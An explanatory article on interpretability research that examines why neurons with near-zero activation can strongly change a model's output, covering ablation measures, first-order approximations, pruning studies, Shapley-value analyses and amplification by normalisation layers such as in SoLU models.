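# Neurons with low activation and large effect: single-neuron and distributed explanations of model outputs

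## Neurons, activations and what ablation measures

A neural network computes its output through many small units called neurons. On any given input, each neuron outputs one number, its activation, which later units use in their calculations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why a network gave a particular answer, commonly measure how strongly a neuron activated and how much the answer changes when they overwrite its activation and run the network again. These two measurements are often both large or both small, but some neurons have activations near zero on an input, and overwriting them still changes the output greatly. These cases bear on an old question about whether single neurons are meaningful parts of a network or only groups of neurons are.

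### One neuron, step by step

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a long vector of numbers for each one. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to that vector, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of a computation on that token's vector alone. The running sum is the residual stream, as defined in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

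The neurons at issue are inside the MLP. A layer typically has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). To compute one of them, the network takes the residual stream at one token position, rescales it (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies the resulting vector x by the neuron's input weights:

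z = w_in · x + b

The number z is the pre-activation, and b is a constant. The network then applies a nonlinear function f, and the result is the activation, a = f(z). The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, uses a smoother function called GELU, which gives small negative outputs for mildly negative inputs.

The activation a multiplies a second vector, the neuron's output weights w_out, and the layer adds the product a × w_out to the residual stream along with the products from its other neurons. Because the layer's output is the sum of these products (plus a constant in some models), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) could treat the layer as a memory, with the input weights as keys and the output weights as values. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the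 same decomposition to study arithmetic neuron by neuron. After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

Leaving aside the final rescaling, a neuron with activation a directly adds a × (w_out · u) to the logit of the token with vector u. If a is 0.02 and w_out · u is 1.5, it adds 0.03 logits, which would rarely change an answer. A much larger effect must come from somewhere else, for instance later layers that amplify the small change.

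Many newer models use a gated neuron, a design that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed for transformers. It improves performance for reasons that *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes as poorly understood. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and so two weighted sums. For the form in Llama and OLMo, two families of open models, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation (without constants) as

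a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. "Activation" here means the whole product.

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so "low" has to mean close to zero. Because the activation is a product, it can be small when either factor is small. If the gate's sum is 3 and the other sum is 0.01, the gate is wide open but the activation is only about 0.03. If the gate's sum is −4 and the other sum is 0.4, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about −0.03. Someone who records only activations can't tell which factor made them small.

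Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for any single dimension of any component's output. Others use it more narrowly, for one coordinate of the MLP's activations before the output weights are applied. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one could apply a random linear transformation to a word embedding, undo it in the next set of weights and have an identical model, so no single coordinate of the embedding is special. The coordinates of the MLP's activations are special because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. On a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues also needed only about a hundredth as many units to account for the model's behaviour when they used MLP activations instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output.

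### Removing a neuron

To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with another value and run the model again, letting everything downstream recompute. For any measure m of the output, the counterfactual effect of the neuron is

effect = m(original run) − m(ablated run)

A common choice of m is the logit difference, the score of one candidate output minus the score of another. After "The parents", for example, m could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If m is 4 in the original run and 1 in the ablated run, the effect is 4 − 1 = 3, and "are" still scores higher than "is", but by a smaller margin. An effect above 4 would mean that "is" scored higher after ablation. A negative effect would mean that the neuron had been raising the score of "is" relative to "are". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines the effect this way. Li and Janson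 (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure loss instead, where higher is worse, and subtract in the opposite order, so under both conventions a positive effect means that ablation made the model's performance worse.

Three replacement values are standard. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which removes the neuron's output weights from the layer's sum. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some collection of inputs. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input. In each case, the residual stream changes by (a′ − a) × w_out, where a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement, so the measured effect depends on a′ as much as on a.

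The choice of which token positions to ablate also matters, and is easier to overlook. Yavuz overwrites activations only at the last token of the prompt, while *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) ablates every position except the first. A neuron whose activation matters only at an early token could show no effect in the first set-up and a large one in the second. A description of "the effect of neuron n" therefore needs to specify m, a′ and the positions.

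### Three senses of "low activation"

"Low" is just as incomplete. It can mean that an activation is near zero, that it is low for the neuron (below the values that neuron usually takes), or that it is low for the layer (smaller than the activations of most other neurons there on the same input). Here are four invented neurons in a layer whose median activation is about 1:

| Neuron | Activation on this input | Its usual range | Near zero? | Low for the neuron? | Low for the layer? |
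|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 | yes | no | yes |
| B | 2.1 | 2.4 to 2.7 | no | yes | no |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | no | no | yes |
| D | 0.01 | 1 to 3 | yes | yes | yes |

Neuron A's activation is close to zero but unusually high for that neuron, whereas Neuron B's is far from zero but unusually low for it. Real neurons do behave like Neuron B. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, for their effect on its answers to questions about capital cities. Their activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from each neuron's own average across questions by only 0.12. An activation of 2.1 would therefore be very low for such a neuron, though still far from zero.

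Only some networks have a clear line between active and inactive neurons. ReLU outputs exact zeros, so in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis (2024) could sort the neurons of Meta's OPT models into activated and not activated. In some layers of the largest model they analysed, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. GELU and Swish activations are almost never exactly 0, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive.

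*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports mean activations on the order of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in Llama, Mistral and several other models, whereas GPT-2's means are often clearly different from zero. But a mean near zero does not show that a unit is inactive, because large positive and negative values can cancel. Averaging over a passage can also hide a large activation on a single token. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0 on 49 tokens and 5 on the fiftieth has an average of 0.1.

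Comparing activations between neurons can be misleading. Dividing a gated neuron's w_in by ten and multiplying its w_out by ten makes every activation a tenth as large, but the network still computes exactly the same function. A neuron's activation can therefore be near zero, or low for the layer, merely because its w_out is long. The size of its contribution, |a| times the length of w_out, is a fairer basis for comparison. Rescaling doesn't change the order of a neuron's own activations, so a value that is "low for the neuron" remains so.

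### Reading a neuron from its strongest inputs

Researchers usually ignore low activations when they try to find out what a neuron represents. They run a large body of text through the model, sort the passages by the neuron's activation and look for what the top ones have in common. Sajjad and colleagues describe an early version from 2017, in which the researchers extracted the twenty five-word contexts that activated each neuron most and named the shared concept by hand. In a corpus of a million tokens, twenty contexts would cover 0.002% of the neuron's recorded activations.

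Language models now do much of the labelling. Arora and colleagues used neuron descriptions from a procedure that generated 20 candidates per neuron and kept the one from which a second model could best predict the real activations. This is a stricter test than a reader's impression of the top passages, but it still checks descriptions against activations, not effects. Sajjad and colleagues make the same criticism of sorting methods in general, which link a neuron to a concept without showing that the model's prediction depends on it.

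A feature is a property of the input, or a role in the computation, that a neuron may represent. The word has no agreed definition, and Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing to any. Typical examples are curve detectors in image models and a singular-plural direction in language models.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks the explanation of a neuron into single, testable conditions and clusters them by meaning. In one of its examples, one cluster concerns causation and another concerns the use of prepositions.

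The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, each spread over many neurons. The overlap causes interference. For example, if five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and showed that they adopt such arrangements when each feature is rarely present, since rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out some of the interference. They said it was unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, a neuron's small activation may be interference from some other feature, or the neuron's share of a feature that hundreds of neurons carry together.

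Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the hypothesis in October 2026, in an essay arguing that neural networks are "already clean". One textbook polysemantic neuron, in an early image model, activates on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks this is because both contain a pointed V-shaped contour, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, he classified about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) as having one main job. For GPT-2 XL, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with 1.7% of all its neurons in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

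These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, summarises the claim as one central concept per neuron, perhaps with small offshoots and "some use of low-level activations". On that reading, a neuron could have one clear job when it activates strongly and quite different uses near zero without changing the 90% figure.

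### One neuron or many

A single-neuron explanation of an output names one neuron and says what it represents and does. Arora and colleagues describe a good candidate in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, they picked out a neuron whose automatic description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. They multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2. On most questions, this alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, which fits the neuron's description.

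In a distributed explanation, an output depends on a set of neurons, or a direction across many neurons, and no single neuron is enough to explain it. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in the base version of the same model. When they mean-ablated all but about 200 neurons, the logit difference stayed close to normal, and when they ablated those 200 instead, it nearly disappeared. Describing any one of the 200 would not explain why the model writes "are".

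The explanation of the capital neuron is persuasive because intervening on the neuron changes the output in the way its most activating inputs would lead us to expect. We lack this agreement for a neuron that is nearly inactive on the input being studied. Its description is based on other inputs, on which it was strongly active, and those may have nothing to do with this one. If removing the neuron still changes the answer, it is unclear what the experiment shows about what the neuron represents.

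## Why a small activation can have a large effect

The effect of ablating a neuron depends on how much its activation changes and how much the output changes per unit of activation. Setting a nearly inactive neuron to zero changes its activation only slightly, but the answer can still change if the output is sensitive enough to that activation.

### The first-order rule

Suppose the prompt and the weights stay fixed and only one neuron's activation varies. The output measure m is then a function of a single number, and ablation moves along its curve from m(a) to m(a′). The slope of the curve at the original activation is the neuron's sensitivity, s = dm/da. If the curve is close to a straight line between a and a′, then

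effect = m(a) − m(a′) ≈ (a − a′) × s

This first-order approximation uses the slope of the curve and ignores any bending. With zero ablation, a′ is 0, so the effect is about a × s. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) apply the same formula to language model components, because calculating slopes takes much less compute than ablating every component in turn.

In an invented example, a model's logit for "are" is 0.8 higher than its logit for "is". Neuron A has an activation of 4.0 and a sensitivity of 0.05, and neuron B has an activation of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 5. Neither is one of the four neurons in the earlier table. Zeroing A reduces the logit difference by 4.0 × 0.05 = 0.2 to 0.6, so "are" still has the higher logit. Zeroing B instead reduces it by 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to −0.2, so "is" now has the higher logit. B has five times the effect of A, although its activation is a twentieth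 as large.

If B is a gated neuron, its activation may be small only because its output weight vector has a large norm. Rescaling the weights would change B's activation and sensitivity in opposite directions and leave their product unchanged, so zeroing B would still remove 1.0. But scale can't fully explain an activation that is low compared with the neuron's usual level, such as 0.2 on this prompt when it is usually about 3.

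If the activation is exactly 0, zero ablation does nothing, however large the sensitivity. Only a nonzero replacement value can then produce an effect.

### Output weights and everything downstream

A neuron affects the output only by adding a × w_out to the residual stream, so its sensitivity splits into two parts:

s = w_out · g

Here g is the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer, at the neuron's token position. Each entry of g is the rate at which m changes when the corresponding dimension of the stream changes.

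All neurons in the same layer and at the same token position share the same g, so if one is a hundred times as sensitive as another, its output weight vector w_out must be longer or line up better with g. Training has fixed w_out, so any change in a neuron's sensitivity from one prompt to the next comes from g, which depends on activations in the rest of the network. A neuron can therefore have an activation of 0.2 on two prompts but have a large effect on only one of them.

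The gradient g combines a direct route to the output with many indirect ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a unit's direct effect as the change in the output when that unit's value changes and all other units keep theirs. For the logit difference between "are" and "is", the direct part of g is w_out · (u_are − u_is), if we again ignore the final rescaling. Only neurons at the token position where the model makes its prediction have a direct effect. Neurons at earlier positions can influence the prediction only through attention heads, which move information between positions.

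Neuron B's sensitivity of 5 could come mostly from its effect on later neurons. For example, each unit of B's activation might directly add 0.1 to the logit difference and also raise the pre-activation of an already active neuron in a later layer by 10. If that neuron adds 0.49 to the logit difference for each unit of its own activation, B's indirect effect is 10 × 0.49 = 4.9 per unit, and the total is 5. At an activation of 0.2, B then contributes 0.02 logits directly and 0.98 indirectly. Someone who looked only at which words B's output weights promote would conclude that it hardly mattered. The 4.9 could also come from a hundred later neurons supplying 0.049 each, and normalisation layers can enlarge a small contribution.

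A neuron's effects through different routes can also cancel. Kramár and colleagues found two units in MLP layers whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. They interpret such high ratios as a sign that indirect effects offset most of the direct effect. A neuron whose output vector is long and points towards the right word may therefore still have a small total effect.

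### Size and importance in research on pruning

Researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s when they tried to make trained networks smaller by pruning them. They needed to know which parts were unnecessary, and the obvious candidates were the small ones.

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons why judging a unit by the size of its outgoing weights could mislead. The effects of several large weights may cancel. The units receiving its output may be near saturation, where more input barely changes their own output. Those units may also have small outgoing weights. Or the first unit's activity may be almost constant, so that a fixed number could replace it.

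They proposed to measure a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. This is the counterfactual effect under zero ablation, with training error as the measure. Computing it exactly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a slope. They imagined a gate α that multiplies the unit's activation, where α = 1 gives the normal network and α = 0 removes the unit, and used the slope of the error at α = 1. By the chain rule, this slope is the unit's activation times the slope of the error with respect to that activation, so the estimate is the first-order rule with a replacement value of 0.

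In one test, a small network had four inputs but needed only the first to get every answer right. After training, the measured relevance of the first input was 5.36, and that of the other three was negligible. The slope-based estimates were much smaller in absolute terms, but they also indicated that only the first input mattered. The second input was partly correlated with the answer, and its connection had an average strength of 1.23, compared with 3.15 for the first, so by weight it looked over a third as important.

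Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), made the corresponding point about individual weights. They defined a weight's saliency as the change in training error when someone deletes it, and set out to replace the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency". Their estimate for a weight u is

saliency ≈ ½ × h × u²

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight, a measure of how sharply the error curves. A weight of 0.1 with h = 200 has a saliency of 1, whereas a weight of 1 with h = 0.5 has a saliency of 0.25. The formula has no first-order term because training ends near a minimum, where the average slope of the error is close to zero. Nothing forces the slope of a logit difference on one prompt to be zero, so the first-order term is usually there to use when we ablate a neuron.

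They tested this on a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. The predicted error matched the actual error for roughly the first 800 deletions, then diverged from it, partly because the formula treats each deletion as independent of the others. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) warned that pruning by size often removes the wrong weights, since "small weights can be necessary for low error".

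Size is sometimes a good guide, however. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and compared each hidden neuron's contribution to accuracy with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. The two were almost uncorrelated in networks with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, and more correlated in larger networks. When training included an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero, the correlation was high at every network size. Whether size is a good guide therefore seems to depend on how the network was trained and how much spare capacity it has.

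### The measure and the margin

Zeroing neuron B flipped the answer because the model only narrowly preferred "are". The ablation lowered the logit difference by 1, from 0.8 to -0.2. If "are" and "is" are treated as the only two candidates, the probability of "are" fell from 0.69 to 0.45. Had the difference started at 5, the same ablation would have left it at 4, and the probability would have fallen only from 0.993 to 0.982.

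| Starting logit difference | After zeroing B | Probability of "are" before | Probability after | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | changes |
| 5 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.982 | stays the same |

B's effect on the logit difference is 1.0 in both rows, but it changes the answer only in the first, so a count of changed answers would miss its effect in the second. Measured by loss (the negative logarithm of the probability), the effect in the second row can be described either as a rise of about 0.011 or as a near tripling, from 0.0067 to 0.018. Anyone who claims that a neuron with low activation has "a large effect" therefore needs to state the measure and how close the decision was. On prompts where the model is nearly undecided, many neurons can flip the answer, including weak ones.

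The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two neurons. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units on a problem with sixteen cases. One unit learned the general rule, which covers fifteen cases, and the other learned the single exception. When relevance was estimated from the slope of the absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit appeared slightly more relevant. This happened because the slope of the squared error shrinks towards zero as an output approaches its target, and the network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases more accurately than the exception. The slope of a probability also shrinks when a model is confident. At a logit difference of 0.8, the probability of "are" changes by about 0.21 per unit of logit difference, but at a difference of 5 it changes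 by only about 0.007.

### Where the straight line fails

The first-order rule uses the slope at the original activation, which may differ greatly from the slope nearby. Suppose that a later ReLU unit receives the input 10 − 60a from an early neuron with activation a. At a = 0.2 the input is 10 − 12 = −2, so the later unit is off. A slight change in a leaves it off, so the slope is zero and the first-order rule predicts no effect. But setting a to zero raises the input to 10, which turns the later unit on with an activation of 10. If each unit of that activation lowers the logit difference by 0.3, the ablation lowers it by 3. Neither the early neuron's small activation nor its sensitivity would have revealed that it was suppressing a strong influence on the answer.

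The rule can also overestimate an effect. At a = 0.16, the later unit receives 0.4 and is on, and its activation falls by 60 for each increase of 1 in a. If a is raised to 0.5, the rule predicts a fall of 20.4. The activation can fall only from 0.4 to 0, so the prediction is about fifty times too large.

Kramár and colleagues describe failures of the first kind in real language models. On the original input, a component feeds into a flat region of a nonlinear function, and the replacement value moves the function's input out of that region. In Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, they found many important components that the linear estimate ranked far too low. These were especially common among the inputs to attention, where the softmax function flattens once one token receives nearly all the weight.

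In the ReLU example, the bend is in the later unit. If the error came mostly from the neuron's own nonlinearity instead, we could correct the estimate easily. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested where the error comes from by adding the next term of the approximation, which is ½ × δ² × the second derivative of m for a replacement that changes an activation by δ. In three families of models, the curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. So the error comes mainly from the response of later layers, as in the example.

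They also measured the size of the errors on fourteen combinations of model and task. For each, they took the five components with the largest true effects and compared those effects with the linear estimates. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that just four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2.

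Those figures may exaggerate the problem for neurons, since they largely concern attention heads and neurons' pre-activations. When Zhang and Wang applied their curvature correction to activations, it reduced the error by only 2% to 7%, which they attribute to the output already being nearly linear in a neuron's activation. If so, the first-order rule should usually work well for activations. But their result doesn't exclude cases like the suppressed unit. While that unit is off, both the first and second derivatives are zero, so a curvature correction would miss the effect too. Only ablating a particular quiet neuron can show how large its effect is.

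### Activity and contribution in a small recurrent network

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of a real neuron with hardly any activity and a large contribution. The study is aimed at neuroscientists, who often infer what a brain cell does from recordings of its activity, and it examines how well such recordings indicate what a unit contributes to the output. It measures contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

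To calculate it for a network, imagine removing all the units and putting them back one at a time. When unit i returns to a set S of units that are already back, its credit is

Δ_i(S) = v(S with i) − v(S)

where v is the network's output. The Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of return. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, list the properties that make the division fair. Interchangeable units receive equal values, a unit that never changes the output receives zero, and the values of all the units add up to the output of the intact network.

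For example, a neuron might add two inputs, 0.1 and 2, and apply tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps its output between −1 and 1. If both inputs start at 0 and the small one is restored first, the output rises from 0 to 0.100. If it is restored second, the output rises from 0.964 to 0.970. The small input's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.053. The large input's Shapley value is 0.917, and the two values add up to the full output, 0.970. Ordinary ablation removes the small input while the large one is present, so it would measure only the second increase, about 0.006.

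Fakhar and colleagues began with three toy examples, each using thirty sine waves of different frequencies and amplitudes as inputs to one artificial neuron. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's contribution to the output was identical to the wave itself. When the neuron added them and doubled the result, each contribution was twice the size of its wave but had the same shape, so activity and contribution were still perfectly correlated. When the neuron applied tanh to the sum, the contributions were distorted. Applying tanh to each wave separately would not give the same distortion, because the distortion of one wave depended on the values of all the others at that moment.

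In the tanh example, contribution is no longer simply related to activity, but tanh alone can't make a small activity important. Its slope never exceeds 1, so an input's contribution can't be larger than the input itself. Amplification requires a later step that multiplies what it receives, as the doubling does.

Their trained network had both properties. It was an echo state network, a recurrent network whose units feed their activations back to one another at every time step through random, fixed connections. Training adjusts only the readout, a weighted sum of the units' activations that gives the output. This network had 36 tanh units, and the researchers trained it to continue the Mackey–Glass series, a standard example of a chaotic sequence. They then disconnected the real series, and the network generated the continuation from its own previous outputs with a mean squared error of 0.0049.

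The 36 units can be ordered in too many ways to try them all, so the researchers sampled orders at random. They removed a unit by setting all its connections to zero. They recorded the output at each time step, so they could measure how each unit's contribution varied over time and compare it directly with the unit's activity.

Node 32's activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. The researchers call this activity "almost negligible", yet the node contributed heavily to the generated series. Across the network, activity and contribution were positively correlated for some nodes, negatively correlated for others, and uncorrelated for others still. When the researchers compared the nodes with the most positive correlation, the most negative correlation and no correlation, the nodes' activities looked very similar but their contributions did not.

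The readout weights account for part of this. Node 22, which had the largest readout weight, had a small range of activity but a contribution that varied widely. Node 12, which had the smallest, showed the opposite pattern, and a node with the median weight fell in between. The pattern held across 50 random seeds. The first-order rule predicts this, since the readout weight is the direct part of a node's sensitivity. Some of the dissociation between activity and contribution is therefore a matter of scale, because a regression will give a large weight to a useful but low-amplitude signal.

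A large contribution in this study is not quite the same as a large counterfactual effect. The Shapley value averages over many damaged versions of the network, while ablation compares the intact network with a single damaged version. In an earlier network that played the arcade game Space Invaders, Fakhar and Hilgetag found that removing one neuron alone barely changed the score, although its Shapley value was the highest. We therefore can't infer from node 32's contribution how much the output would change if we removed that node alone.

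Fakhar and colleagues also retrained the readout after each removal to keep the network stable. A unit's contribution can therefore include changes in the weights on other units, which ordinary ablation excludes. They argue that retraining didn't create the pattern, because the 50 repetitions gave the same result. But if those repetitions also involved retraining, the matching results show only that the pattern is stable, not how much retraining adds to it.

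The task itself may inflate the contributions. A network that generates a chaotic series from its own outputs can magnify a tiny disturbance over time. Removing a unit can therefore shift the peaks and troughs and produce large differences at individual time steps, even if the new series is just as realistic. A transformer computing the logits for one token has no such loop. However, the researchers saw a similar mismatch between activity and contribution in a second network, a 100-unit model that produced sine waves of a requested frequency. Both networks are tiny and have a single hidden layer. The researchers expect activity to become a weaker guide to contribution with each further layer, but left this for later work to test.

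## Small contributions enlarged by normalisation layers

Transformers can amplify small activations in every layer. Before each attention block, each MLP and the unembedding, a normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. If the stream is small, this enlarges everything in it, including the contributions of nearly inactive neurons.

### Dividing a vector by its own scale

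GPT-2 uses a version called LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it as

LN(x) = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector's entries and σ is their standard deviation, including a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learned parameters γ and β scale and shift each entry separately. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries and doesn't subtract the mean. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes it as widely used in modern language models, and *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 uses it.

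The vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. Leaving aside γ and β, both versions turn it into (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). They turn (0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3) into the same vector, because its standard deviation is also a tenth as large. Shrinking the whole vector to a tenth makes the output ten times as sensitive to each entry, so activation times sensitivity, the product in the first-order rule, doesn't change. Something similar happens in whole models. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* reports that the disturbance from halving or doubling weights throughout a model stayed small, which is consistent with each RMSNorm partly undoing the change.

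Normalisation divides every entry of a vector by the same number, so it never makes a contribution larger relative to its neighbours. In a stream with a scale of 10, a contribution of 0.02 shrinks to 0.002 along with everything else. Whether a small contribution grows therefore depends on the size of the stream around it, which varies a lot. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium the stream at the first token of a text is typically close to ten times as long as at other tokens, so the same contribution is nearly ten times as large after normalisation at a later token.

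### SoLU, a function that shrinks weak activations

The most direct evidence that features can hide in small activations comes from an attempt to get rid of polysemantic neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP with a function of their own, SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

In this formula, x is the vector of pre-activations of the layer's neurons. The softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest pre-activations. Each neuron's activation is its pre-activation times its share. A feature with a dedicated neuron keeps nearly all of its strength, while a feature in superposition shrinks because it is spread weakly across many neurons.

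The neurons became much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The researchers then added a LayerNorm straight after SoLU. With this change, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size, and the gain in interpretability remained.

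A layer of four neurons shows what the extra LayerNorm does (again without γ and β):

| Pre-activations | Activations after SoLU | After the extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 4, 1, 0) | (0.04, 3.58, 0.04, 0) | (−0.57, 1.73, −0.57, −0.60) |

The activations in the first row are about five times as large as those in the second, but LayerNorm passes the same vector to the rest of the network in both cases. If we zero the third neuron, LayerNorm outputs (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) in both rows. Ablating the neuron therefore has the same effect, lowering the third entry from 1 to −0.58, whether its activation was 1.96 or 0.37.

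In the third row, the first and third neurons still have the weak pattern, but the second neuron is strongly active. After LayerNorm, the first and third entries exceed the fourth by only 0.03, compared with 2 in the second row, because the strong neuron increases LayerNorm's divisor and receives most of the softmax's total. A weak pattern can therefore pass through this layer at full strength only when no neuron in the layer is strongly active.

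Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm to their models hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They came to believe that at least part of the improvement in performance came from LayerNorm letting superposition back in through the smaller activations. On this hypothesis, a SoLU layer has some features that align with single neurons and dominate whenever they are present, and others that are spread across neurons and matter only when the first kind are absent.

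### What the small activations contained

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, typically 20 per neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They did this for 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the neurons from ordinary models were interpretable, compared with about 60% of those from SoLU models. At 64 layers, the difference was smaller, with 33% interpretable in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model.

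These figures describe only strong activations. The researchers later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron with one clear meaning at high activations may not have one in general. There was already a hint of this in the original results. One annotator judged only about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two annotators. In later conversations, that annotator seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations.

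The researchers looked for hidden features by collecting passages at many levels of a neuron's activation, both before and after the extra LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had a strong impression that many more passages did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm, especially where the activation was low. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts. At low activations, unrelated passages were much more common after LayerNorm than before.

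This is what we would expect if LayerNorm were enlarging activations that belong to other features. But the sorting was informal and covered one neuron, and the person doing it knew which passages came from which side of the LayerNorm. It also examined what the small activations respond to, but not whether removing them changes the output. The evidence that they affect the output is that models performed worse without LayerNorm, and the researchers call this evidence circumstantial. Those models could also have performed worse because poorly scaled activations made them harder to train.

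LayerNorm may also change what the neurons learn. The researchers trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. So the extra LayerNorm seems to make neurons easier to interpret at high activations, while also allowing features to go unnoticed at low ones.

Ordinary transformers don't have a normalisation layer at this point, so a uniformly weak set of MLP activations stays weak compared with the rest of the residual stream. The SoLU result shows that a network can use small activations in this way when its design allows it, but this doesn't mean that every weakly active neuron in GPT-2 or Llama is amplified in the same way.

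### Neurons that act through the divisor

Normalisation can also let a neuron influence the output when its direct contribution to the logits is negligible. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied such neurons in the last MLP layer of several language models. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

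These neurons had long looked odd. Their output weights are unusually large, which suggests they are useful, because training steadily shrinks weights that aren't. But when Stolfo and colleagues multiplied those weights by the unembedding matrix, the results hardly varied from one token to another. A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.

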